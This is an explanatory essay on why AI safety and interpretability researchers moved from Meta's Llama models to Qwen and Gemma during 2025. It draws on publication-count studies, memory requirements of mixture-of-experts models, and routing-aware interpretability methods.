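# Why alignment and interpretability researchers moved away from Llama in 2025

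## Why safety researchers used Llama, and what they could choose from in 2025

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta began releasing in February 2023. A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Llama is an open-weight model because people can download its weights. The term applies whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which people can use through a website or a programming interface (an API) but cannot download.

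From 2023 to early 2025, Llama was the default model for academic safety research that needed access to a model's weights. Most of this research is in alignment or interpretability. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how such efforts fail. Interpretability researchers study how a network gets from its input to its output. During 2025, many people in both fields turned to two other model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and used Llama less, though some research still relied on it.

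### What researchers do with weights

Researchers can do plenty of safety work without a model's weights, by sending prompts to a closed model and scoring the answers. Other experiments measure or change what happens inside the model, which requires the weights. As a language model processes text, each of its layers (the successive stages of the computation) produces activations, numbers that the next layer takes as input. A researcher with the weights can record the activations, look for a pattern that accompanies, say, the refusal of a harmful request, and then add or remove that pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset, perhaps to give it a bad habit on purpose and test whether a detection method finds it. A downloaded model stays the same, so another group can load the same weights two years later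 and run the same experiment.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) counts how often papers do each of these things. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers chose eight open model families, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and two early generations of Qwen, and searched a large corpus of scholarly articles for papers that name one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers, 516 distinct papers in all, published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 242 described work that required access to weights. Some papers used more than one family, so the study's percentages are based on 258 entries.

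Fine-tuning was the most common use, at 67%. Examining a model's internals, the category closest to interpretability, was at 27%, as was compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on less hardware. A further 16% modified a model in some other way. In one of these cases, which is plainly safety work, a group in Singapore examined the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models, found several that safe behaviour depended on, and edited them so that the models better resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

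For comparison, the CSET team gathered 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, all of which relied on prompting. When the team searched specifically for papers that fine-tuned closed models, it found eight, all of which used OpenAI's API. That service accepted at most 512MB of training data without special permission, down from 1GB before OpenAI lowered the limit during the study. It also offered only a handful of settings and reported only a few measures of training progress. Companies also retire old versions of their models, and Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can then replicate findings that rest on those versions.

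Some experiments can be done with either kind of access. One team in the CSET sample used the API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few adversarial examples, which weakened its refusals of harmful requests, and got a similar result with Llama 2. Researchers who edit layers or trace activations, however, have to choose an open model.

The CSET study covers research of all kinds, mostly in computer science, and does not single out safety. It also caps each model family at 100 papers, so its main counts cannot show Llama's share of research. The study's underlying keyword searches, run between September 2024 and January 2025, give a rough hint. Among papers with at least two citations, they found 522 that mention Llama 2 and 35 that mention the first Qwen models, which came out only two months later. The searches counted mentions rather than uses, but the gap is still very large.

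### How Llama became the default

Meta presented Llama 2 partly as a model for safety research. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that the fine-tuning behind closed products is often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce, which holds back alignment research. In July 2023 they released models of 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, each with an additional version for conversation. They had also trained a 34B model, but held it back because they lacked time to test it for dangerous behaviour. The Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 4* (2025) calls Llama 2 the open standard for academic research in its time.

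Llama 3 followed in April 2024 at 8B and 70B. Three months later, Llama 3.1 improved both and added a 405B model. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announced text models of 1B and 3B that September, along with two larger models that also accept images. Meta made the small ones by cutting parts out of the 8B model and training what remained to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. Llama 3.3, an updated 70B model, came out on 6 December 2024. A university group starting a project that winter could therefore choose a Llama to suit anything from a single modest graphics processor (GPU) to a cluster.

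Those models also resembled each other closely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the series, says the design differs little from that of the first two generations and attributes the gains mainly to better data and more training. The sizes differ mostly in depth and width. The 8B model has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while the 70B model has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers. Code for studying activations in the small model should need few changes for the large one, so a researcher can develop a method on the 8B model, which takes less compute, and then check whether the result holds at 70B. Interconnects gives much the same reason why academics like model series that come in several sizes.

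Software support also helped. Many researchers write their neural-network code in the PyTorch library, and vLLM is a program for running language models quickly. *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes Meta's work with the developers of both tools to support the new models from the first day. By then, Meta counted more than 300 million downloads across all Llama versions.

In Meta's own benchmark table from July 2024, Google's Gemma 2 9B beats Llama's 8B model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (72.3 to 69.4). Llama leads by a wide margin on a coding test (72.6 to 54.3) and by a smaller one on following instructions. A researcher choosing on scores alone could have justified either. The range of sizes, the familiar design and the earlier papers that used it probably did as much as the scores to keep researchers with Llama.

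### Kinds of model

Developers train a language model in two stages, and researchers often want the model that each one produces. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for Llama 3 was about 15 trillion tokens long. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer tunes the base model on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Meta also did Llama 3's safety training at this stage. Meta released both versions of every Llama 3 and 3.1 model, so researchers could compare the two to see what the tuning had changed, or tune the base model differently.

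All the Llama text models up to 3.3 are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. All of its parameters must be held in memory, but only some of them, the active parameters, are used for any one token. Llama 4 Maverick, introduced in Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), has 400B total parameters and 17B active ones. Some of its layers are dense, and the others each contain 128 experts plus a shared one. In those MoE layers, a token passes through the shared expert and one of the 128.

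Meta had considered this design for Llama 3 but chose a dense model because it trains more stably. It adopted the design for Llama 4 on the grounds that an MoE model reaches higher quality than a dense one for the same amount of training computation. That advantage is useful to a company that trains very large models and serves them to millions of people, but a laboratory with two GPUs is concerned mainly with memory.

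Developers train a reasoning model to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. The chain can be many times longer than the answer, and safety researchers can use it to study a new question, whether the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its conclusion. The most important reasoning model for open research in early 2025 was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is very large, but DeepSeek released smaller models alongside it, the R1 distillations, which are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning.

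### The choice in 2025

The table lists the releases that bear most directly on the choice between Llama and its rivals.

| Date | Developer | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | Google | Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope | Small dense models, with interpretability tools for them |
| September 2024 | Alibaba | Qwen2.5 | Seven sizes: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 and the R1 distillations | A large reasoning model, and smaller Qwen and Llama models that reason in writing |
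| March 2025 | Google | Gemma 3 | A new generation of dense models |
| 5 April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | MoE models of 109B and 400B total parameters, each with 17B active |
| April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 | A new generation with both dense and MoE models |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemma Scope 2 | Interpretability tools for Gemma 3 |

Much of this was already available when Llama 4 appeared. Qwen2.5 included 14B and 32B text models, while the Llama 3 series had none between 8B and 70B. In its post on the Llama 4 release, Interconnects argued that an open standard need not be the best model overall, as long as it is a solid family in many shapes and sizes, and named Qwen2.5 as the closest to this at the time. The post was assessing open models in general, and academics were one of several user groups it considered.

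Three reasons to leave Llama, and one to stay, were more specific to safety research. Llama 4 included no small dense model, the kind that most academic groups had been using. Google had released interpretability tools for Gemma, so researchers didn't have to train their own. Qwen and the R1 distillations gave researchers reasoning models small enough to fine-tune and examine. But researchers who left Llama could no longer compare new results with two years of earlier ones from the same models.

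## How far research use of Llama fell, and when

Llama's share of research use has fallen by a little under 30% from its peak, and Qwen is now well ahead of it, but Llama was still the second most used open-weight family in the first half of 2026. These figures come from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446, dated from January 2023 to June 2026, that used a language model in their research. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* describes the decline more starkly, saying that "2025 saw the end of Llama" and that Qwen replaced it as the default.

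### Counting use rather than mentions

A keyword search for Llama finds many papers that didn't use the model, including some that only cite it and a few about the animal. To exclude these, Dunivin filtered articles from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, a large collection of machine-readable papers, in stages. A program first searched for 159 name stems belonging to 98 model families and found at least one in 339,787 papers. For ambiguous names, a classifier then used the surrounding passage to determine whether the name referred to the language model, which cut the number to 220,844. A second classifier removed papers that only mentioned a model, leaving 178,531 that trained, fine-tuned or tested one, or used it as a research tool.

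A third classifier detected statements disclosing that a chatbot had helped with tasks such as editing the manuscript. Dropping those passages removed another 11,080 papers but hardly changed Llama's count, because ChatGPT, GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made up 98.5% of the removals. Dunivin then kept only the papers from January 2023 onwards, leaving a final set of 157,446.

Dunivin tested both classifiers against answers from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first agreed with DeepSeek on about 92% of passages and the second on about 89%. On whether authors had used a model, DeepSeek matched hand-coded answers roughly 92% of the time, so the second classifier may agree with a human reader less than 89% of the time.

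Those figures are also for single passages, and a paper counts as using a model if even one passage is classified as use. A paper that cites Llama six times without using it therefore has six chances to be misclassified. As a result, the counts probably slightly overstate the use of much-cited families such as Llama. This affects the size of Llama's share more than its trend, unless authors also changed how often they cite Llama in passing.

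### Llama's share since 2024

Dunivin splits the papers into 94,274 that used several model families, often to compare them, and 63,172 that used only one. Dunivin treats the first group as a rough proxy for research on AI itself and the second as one for applied work. Safety research falls into both groups. A benchmark of jailbreaks across many models belongs in the first, while a close study of the layers of a single Llama model belongs in the second.

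The table gives the main open-weight families for the first half of 2026. The shares for papers with several families add up to more than 100% because each paper counts once for every family in it.

| Model family | Papers with several families | Share | Papers with one family | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 18,011 | 62.1% | 3,544 | 22.0% |
| Llama | 11,963 | 41.3% | 1,382 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 7,599 | 26.2% | 482 | 3.0% |
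| Gemma | 4,248 | 14.6% | 311 | 1.9% |
| Mistral | 3,520 | 12.1% | 123 | 0.8% |

Among papers that used several model families, Llama's share peaked at 58.7% in 2024 and fell to 41.3% in the first half of 2026. By then Qwen, at 62.1%, had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT models, at 64.6%. Dunivin's totals give an average of about 3.5 families per paper in 2026, compared with 3.4 over the previous three years. Llama's share therefore fell because researchers left it out more often, not because they compared fewer families.

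Among papers that used only one model family, Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and fell to 8.6%, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. Across both groups, authors used Qwen in about 48% of the 45,125 papers from early 2026 and Llama in about 30%.

The numbers for Gemma are much lower. Researchers in general still used Llama almost three times as often as Gemma in papers covering several model families, and more than four times as often in papers covering only one. The general figures therefore support the idea that Qwen displaced Llama, but not that Gemma did. If Gemma overtook Llama anywhere, it was in particular fields, and a count across all of science would not show it.

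### When the change happened

Llama's share peaked in 2024 among papers that used several model families and in 2025 among papers that used only one. Slow publication probably explains part of the difference. Researchers who compare models have a reason to include new ones soon after release, whereas applied researchers may pick a model at the start of a project and publish a year or two later. Medicine, an applied field, is the main topic of 12.3% of the papers with one family and 7.1% of those with several.

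*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures the lag between the release of the newest model family named in a medical study and the study's publication. The median lag was one quarter for preprints (papers posted before peer review) and seven quarters for randomised trials. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a hand-picked set of 40 publications, in which the newest model was a median of 56 days old in preprints and 395 days old in journal articles.

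GPT's decline may also have delayed the second peak. Its share of these papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, and some authors who use only one model family presumably switched from GPT to Llama. That could have kept Llama's share rising into 2025 even if others were already moving from Llama to Qwen. Dunivin's yearly shares fit both explanations.

Publication delay also makes it hard to say when researchers changed models, because few of them report when they ran their experiments. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in applied fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of those available in full text gave the date of the evaluation.

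The model's age is a poor substitute for that date, because researchers often choose a model that is no longer the best. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a rated model, Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 3.5 points between that model and the strongest one then available. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. Preprints can also be well behind. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* includes three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, and their newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

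The uncertainty matters most for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Llama's share of papers that used several model families peaked in 2024 and was lower in 2025, and the experiments in many 2025 papers must have been finished before Llama 4 existed. This hints that the decline began before the release, but a steep fall in the last months of 2025 would also have lowered the year's average. For the wider market, *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

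### What a family's share leaves out

Dunivin's main analysis counts Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 as one family, so a 2026 paper on Llama 3.1 8B counts the same as one on Llama 4 Maverick. The shares therefore cannot show how many researchers adopted Llama 4, or whether those who kept using Llama stayed with the older dense models. Dunivin's program did record release numbers and sizes where authors gave them, so someone could try to separate the releases.

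Some uses of Llama also have little to do with the choice of a model to study. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a way to train reasoning models for safety and tests it on Qwen3 models and R1 distillations. It uses Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe, as a tool, which could count as a use of Llama under Dunivin's definition. The R1 distillations are hard to classify too. The 8B one in this study is based on Llama, so a paper on it could be counted under DeepSeek, Llama or both.

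Although Llama's share of papers that use several model families fell, the number of such papers using Llama each month was almost certainly higher in 2026 than in 2024, when its share peaked at 58.7%. In the first half of 2026, researchers used Llama in 11,963 of these papers, or about 2,000 a month. To match that rate at Llama's 2024 share, they would have had to publish about 40,800 multi-family papers in 2024. Dunivin found only 65,274 for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined, which would leave about 24,500 for 2023 and 2025 together. That is very unlikely in a literature growing this fast, because Dunivin found 29,000 in the first half of 2026 alone.

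The same calculation doesn't show whether monthly use of Llama fell among papers with one family. Authors used Llama in 1,382 of these papers in the first half of 2026, or about 230 a month. Llama's share in 2025 was 12.0%, so the monthly number was higher that year only if there were more than about 23,000 papers with one family. There were 47,047 in total from 2023 to 2025, so 2025 may or may not have had that many.

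Llama's share could fall because newcomers start with Qwen, even if no established Llama user switches. Dunivin also finds that authors at Chinese institutions are much more likely than others to choose Chinese models. Measuring how many people changed their default model would require following the same researchers or laboratories from one paper to the next.

### Counts closer to safety research

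All these figures cover science as a whole. No published count appears to track the use of Llama, Qwen and Gemma over time in alignment or interpretability papers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of mechanistic interpretability, has no chapter on which models researchers use. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations inside a network that cause its behaviour. The review's 15 chapters cover popular methods up to mid-2026, organised by technique.

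Reviews of narrower topics sometimes count the models used. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers interpretability research on syntax up to July 2025. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT, two of its relatives and GPT-2 together account for 62%. Research on syntax is very different from safety research, but the figures illustrate how long interpretability researchers can keep using an early default after newer models arrive. The reviewers attribute BERT's dominance to its early availability, good performance and suitability for many questions. Llama had much the same advantages in safety research, apart from performance.

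*Modelpedia* (2026) is a catalogue of 1,026 findings about how particular models behave, extracted by a language model from papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Among language models, the papers strongly favoured the Llama, GPT and Mistral families. But most of the papers are from the 2025 conference, which had a submission deadline in autumn 2024, so the catalogue describes the field before the supposed move. It also covers only about 15% of papers, selected by an automatic ranking for relevance.

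*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers a field close to safety research, the study of attacks on AI systems that can use tools and take actions. Llama appears in 137 papers, half of the literature the survey covers, and 102 of these evaluate a Llama model directly. This confirms that Llama was widely used in the field, but a single total cannot show whether its use was rising or falling.

Beyond these counts, the only evidence is individual papers, and those from 2026 are mixed. *ThinkSafe* studies Qwen3 and the R1 distillations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers ten models, including Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. *LSSF* (2026), on restoring safety that a model loses in later fine-tuning, uses Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in its main experiments, and Qwen at 3B and 14B to check whether the method works at other sizes. Two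 of these three papers still include Llama among the models they test, but three papers are too few to establish a rate, and others would give a different mix.

Researchers in general can fairly be said to have left Llama, in the sense that it lost its position as the default open model. Most authors who compared several model families in 2024 included Llama, but by 2026 most did not, although thousands still used it. Alignment and interpretability researchers may have moved earlier or later, or not as far. Until someone counts their papers separately, any explanation of their choices must rely on the general figures and on individual studies.

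## The case that Llama 4 had no model small enough

Two days after Meta released Llama 4, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, complained that the new models were too large for much of Llama's audience. Academics and people who run models at home are both "GPU-poor", he wrote, and models that need this much memory "price out even more participants in the open community". He added that Meta had built Scout and Maverick for very different uses, unlike earlier Llamas, whose sizes were closely matched.

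Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave newcomers similar advice in early September 2025. He recommended Alibaba's Qwen3 as a default because it came in a good range of sizes, most of them dense, and could answer with or without a written chain of thought. He considered Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 decent choices for work that didn't need a reasoning model, but said he had "heard bad things" about Llama 4. He called MoE models "a pain for interpretability research". His advice is better evidence of what interpretability researchers wanted than most, because he mentors people entering the field and recommended a competitor's models ahead of his own employer's.

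His stated objection to MoE models is their cost, since larger models need more or bigger GPUs, which he described as expensive and unwieldy. He didn't claim that experts are harder to interpret than the layers of a dense model. A richer laboratory or a smaller MoE model would solve the problem if it is only cost, but extra GPUs won't help if routing itself makes interpretability methods fail. Cost also affects alignment researchers who fine-tune models as much as those who study activations.

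### How much memory the models need

Developers usually publish weights at 16-bit precision, which takes two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter with Adam, the usual training algorithm. Two of those bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient, which indicates how to change it. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that Adam keeps. The table applies both rules and leaves out the memory for the text being processed.

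| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 8B | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 70B | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 218 GB | 1,744 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 17B | 800 GB | 6,400 GB |

The H100, a GPU that many AI laboratories use, has 80 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one, and also on a 24 GB consumer card. The weights alone require two H100s for the 70B model, three for Scout and ten for Maverick, while a standard server holds eight. Meta distributes an 8-bit version of Maverick that fits on such a server, but only of the instruction-tuned model, so a researcher who wants the base model needs the full 800 GB of memory.

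Scout's 17B active parameters reduce computation but not memory. A model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Scout needs about 34 billion operations and Llama 3.3 70B about 140 billion, but Scout's weights take up over 50% more memory. Scout needs this memory because it chooses experts separately for every token in every MoE layer, so the next token may use an expert that the last one skipped. Over a few pages of text, most experts will probably be used. Keeping the idle ones in ordinary computer memory and copying them to the GPU on demand is possible but slow. Compared with Llama 3.1 8B, Scout takes about twice the computation and nearly 14 times the memory.

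Meta advertised Scout as fitting on a single H100, but its 109B parameters fit only if they are compressed to 4 bits each, which brings them down to about 55 GB. *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) reports one developer's measurements on a Mac of 61 GB at 4 bits and 216 GB at 16 bits. It also quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who pointed out that even the 4-bit version was far too big for two Nvidia 4090s, consumer cards with 24 GB each.

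Four-bit compression is fine for chatting with a model but less attractive for studying one, because rounding the weights slightly changes the activations. Researchers would be examining an altered copy of the model, and groups that compressed it differently would have different copies. A careful interpretability paper would probably need to repeat its main results at 16 bits, which would again require three or four H100s.

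Full fine-tuning widens the gap. The 16-byte rule gives a requirement of two H100s for Llama 3.1 8B, 22 for Scout and 80 for Maverick. The rule is rough, but it agrees with a practical test on a later Meta model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives eight H100s, or 640 GB, as the minimum for fully fine-tuning a dense 30B model, for which the rule predicts about 475 GB before any text is loaded. The same test needed only one H100 for LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A group with four H100s could therefore have fine-tuned Scout with LoRA, but the same experiment on an 8B model needs only one GPU.

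Meta chose these sizes to suit its own products. In Dwarkesh Patel's April 2025 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said the company had designed Scout and Maverick to respond quickly and run on one server, for uses it was building internally. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said. He called the two models "mid-size to small", which they are for a company with Meta's data centres.

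### What routing does to interpretability methods

In an MoE layer, a component called the router decides which experts will process each token. *RARE* (2026), which describes a way to steer MoE models, sets out the steps. The router has a matrix $R$ with one row per expert, and multiplies it by the token's activations $h$ to give each expert a score. It converts the scores to probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Rh)$, and keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest values. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts compute:

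$$\mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} p_e f_e(h)$$

Here $f_e$ is the computation that expert $e$ performs. The formula leaves out shared experts such as Maverick's.

Each expert therefore processes only some of the text. To interpret a unit, researchers often collect the passages that activate it and look for what they share. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) does this with a sample of 10 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B reads 20 passages that activate a unit and writes a description of it. A second step tests whether the description helps a model pick out other passages that activate the same unit. If Maverick's routers spread a sample of that size evenly over their 128 experts, each expert would receive about 78,000 tokens, and a unit that responds to something rare might never activate. Researchers can compensate by using more text, which again takes more computing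 time.

A small change to the activations can also change which experts run. Suppose a router that picks one expert scores two of them at 2.10 and 2.05. A researcher adds a small steering vector meant to make the model more honest, and it happens to raise the second score by 0.1. The second expert now runs instead of the first, and the layer's output changes abruptly. If the model's answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether the cause was the vector's direct effect or the change of expert. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of an edit also miss the switch, because a gradient describes only small, smooth changes.

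The software is also more complicated. Most interpretability code uses "hooks" to copy or replace a model's activations at a chosen point. A hook on a whole layer works much the same in an MoE model as in a dense one, but to study individual experts, researchers must also track which tokens went to which expert. Fast implementations often sort tokens by expert and process the experts together, so researchers may need to rewrite the code to access each expert's activations.

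Plenty of safety research avoids most of these problems. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect something such as deception from a model's activations, can read the activations between layers without analyzing the experts, and an SAE can be trained at the same point. Routing causes the most trouble for researchers who trace a computation through the layers, or who edit activations and need to know exactly why the output changed.

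### Experiments on MoE models

Researchers have since found ways to separate the effect of an edit from the effect of switching experts. *RARE* removes the part of a steering vector that changes the router's scores. If $R$ is the router's weight matrix, $h$ is the activation and $u$ is the remaining vector, then $Ru = 0$ and $R(h + u) = Rh$, so the same experts run. Most directions remain available for steering, because a router with 128 experts responds to at most 128 independent directions, while activations often have several thousand dimensions. However, the edit carries into later layers, where it may affect other routers.

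*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) does the reverse by adding a bias to the router's scores to force a choice of experts. Each expert gets the same input as before, so any change in the output must come from the choice. Forcing experts associated with a format changed the text the model wrote, while forcing experts associated with a concept made related words more probable but left the text largely the same. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) also steers models through the router. It raises the scores of the desired experts just above the current maximum and lowers those of unwanted experts just below the minimum, and the router then selects experts as usual. Neither method requires training, and neither has an equivalent in a dense model, so although routing is an extra variable to control for, it also gives researchers another way to experiment.

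Researchers also needed new methods to trace how MoE models recall facts. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that attribution methods built for dense models miss the interaction between routers and experts, and proposes a method that includes it. The researchers applied it to three MoE models and three dense ones, including an early Llama. They found that shared experts handled general tasks such as recognising names, while routed experts specialised in areas such as geography. They then blocked the ten most important experts in Qwen 1.5-MoE and measured how highly the model ranked the right answer to geography questions. That score fell by 43%. In OLMoE, which has fewer layers, it fell by 76%.

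*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) disputes the idea that experts are specialists. The router only multiplies activations by a matrix, so tokens with similar activations get similar scores. An expert can therefore look like a geography specialist just because geographical words have similar activations. Tokens with different activations can also get similar scores, so an expert's tokens needn't share a topic. The blocking experiment still shows that particular experts matter for particular answers, but labelling an expert by the text it receives is riskier than it seems. The question is still open, since *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes the whole expert as the unit to interpret.

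*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the interpretability methods used on dense models also work on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. It is mainly about dense models, but an appendix presents attribution graphs, which map how units inside a model influence one another and the answer, for two Qwen MoE models. One model uses 10 of its 512 experts for each token, and the other uses 8 of 256. On 23 short prompts covering code, arithmetic, factual recall and other tasks, the influence was concentrated in a few experts, which is encouraging because researchers might be able to ignore most of the others. But the team inspected only a handful of graphs by hand, and in five neighbouring layers the procedure discarded every unit in the routed experts. They couldn't say whether those experts mattered less or the method had failed.

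These experiments suggest that the difficulty is mostly practical. Steering, attribution and circuit tracing all produced results on MoE models once researchers adapted the methods. The circuit results are preliminary, though, and don't show that SAEs or transcoders work as well inside experts as in dense layers. Some MoE models are also small. OLMoE has about 7B total parameters and needs less memory than Llama 3.1 8B.

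Most of the methods described here, though, date from 2026, and Llama 4 was released in April 2025. A month after the release, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* called the interpretability of MoE models underexplored. Anyone who adopted Scout that spring would have had to develop methods as well as find the GPUs. When a team did want MoE models for circuit tracing, in October 2026, it chose Qwen's.

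### Whether the older Llamas were enough

The obvious objection to this explanation is that Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B remained available after Llama 4 came out. Their weights were the same, and code written for them kept working. Nanda still considered Llama 3.3 a reasonable choice five months later. A group using the 8B model for a project in March 2025 had no technical reason to abandon it in April.

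Those groups lacked a successor to Llama 3.1 8B, which dated from July 2024. A project that began in the autumn of 2025 would have relied on a model more than a year old, when Alibaba and Google both offered newer dense models. Researchers want their findings to apply to current systems, and reviewers may ask whether they do. Llama 4's lack of a small model therefore explains a gradual loss of new projects much better than a sudden departure. It can't explain any decline before April 2025, and there may have been one, judging by general publication counts.

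Many groups that already used the 70B model could have found the extra GPUs for Scout, but they would have gained fairly little. In Meta's own results, the base version of Scout scored 79.6 on the MMLU knowledge test, against 79.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, though it did better on mathematics (50.3 to 41.6). The instruction-tuned Scout beat Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (57.2 to 50.5), and fell just behind it on a coding test (32.8 to 33.3). Scout could also read images and far longer texts. Lambert expected the long-context base models to be extremely useful for research, but few experiments on refusal or deception need images or long texts.

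Llama 4 drew complaints about more than its size. Meta had promoted Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but the score came from an experimental chat version that Meta didn't release. Lambert called other independent results "medium to bad and confusing", and suspected that faulty hosting caused some of the strangest. When Willison asked Scout for a summary through one service, it repeated a phrase until the output ran out. A Meta executive said the services would need several days to get their versions working properly. Christian Winkler, in *LLMs from Meta* (2025), thought Scout solid but, at first glance, not much better than Qwen2.5 72B.

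Nanda said he had heard bad things about Llama 4, but he didn't say whether they concerned its size, its quality or both. Meta never released a small Llama 4, so it is hard to tell how much each put researchers off. Scout's memory requirements alone are enough to explain why a group with one or two GPUs didn't adopt it. For better-equipped groups, the modest improvement over Llama 3.3 probably mattered more.

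### Little Llama and Muse Glimmer

Meta planned a small Llama 4 model, known internally as Little Llama. Zuckerberg told Patel that the 8B had been the most popular Llama 3 model and that Llama 4 would have one too. He expected it "probably over the next few months". Willison hoped Llama 4 would gain more sizes, as Llama 3 had, including a model of about 3B for his phone and one of 22B to 24B for his laptop.

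Little Llama apparently never came out. Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and *Life After Llama* called it the company's first AI model in a year. A list of models on Meta's developer site includes Llama 3, Llama 4 and the Muse models, but no later Llama. The smallest Llama 4 release was Llama Guard 4, a 12B safety classifier that can't replace a general language model.

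Meta returned to small open-weight models on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a dense model of about 30B parameters. Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* (2026), described it as Meta's first open-weight language model since Llama. At 16 bits, the model needs about 59 GB and runs on one H100. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a 4-bit version takes 17 GB, fits on a 24 GB consumer card and loses an average of 1% across 15 benchmarks. Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), considered its Apache 2.0 licence a clear improvement on Llama's.

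Glimmer also needs little memory for long texts, which helps anyone who studies chains of thought. A model stores some intermediate values for every token it has read, and Raschka puts this at 52 KiB per token for Glimmer and 840 KiB for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Over 50,000 tokens, that comes to less than 3 GB for Glimmer and about 43 GB for Gemma. Qwen3.6 27B needs nearly as little as Glimmer, at 64 KiB per token.

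Glimmer fills only part of the gap that Llama 4 left. It comes in one size, so researchers can't develop a method on a small version and check it on a larger one. Its weights take nearly four times as much memory as Llama 3.1 8B's. Its reasoning can be turned down but not off, so researchers can't compare the same model with and without a chain of thought. Its design is closer to Gemma's than to Llama's, according to Raschka, so old Llama code may need changes. It also arrived 16 months after Llama 4, when Qwen and Gemma already had dense models of about the same size. Raschka notes that it ranked slightly behind Qwen3.6 27B on an independent index.

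Meta's next open-weight release was another very large MoE model. On 15 October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark, which has 816B total parameters and 42B active, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. At 16 bits, the weights would take about 1,630 GB, twice as much as Maverick's.

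## The case that Gemma's released tools drew interpretability work

Google DeepMind tried to win over interpretability researchers directly, while Meta built its open models around its own products. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2. An SAE is a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large set, to help people interpret them. In its announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the company said it hoped the tools would "make Gemma 2 the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research".

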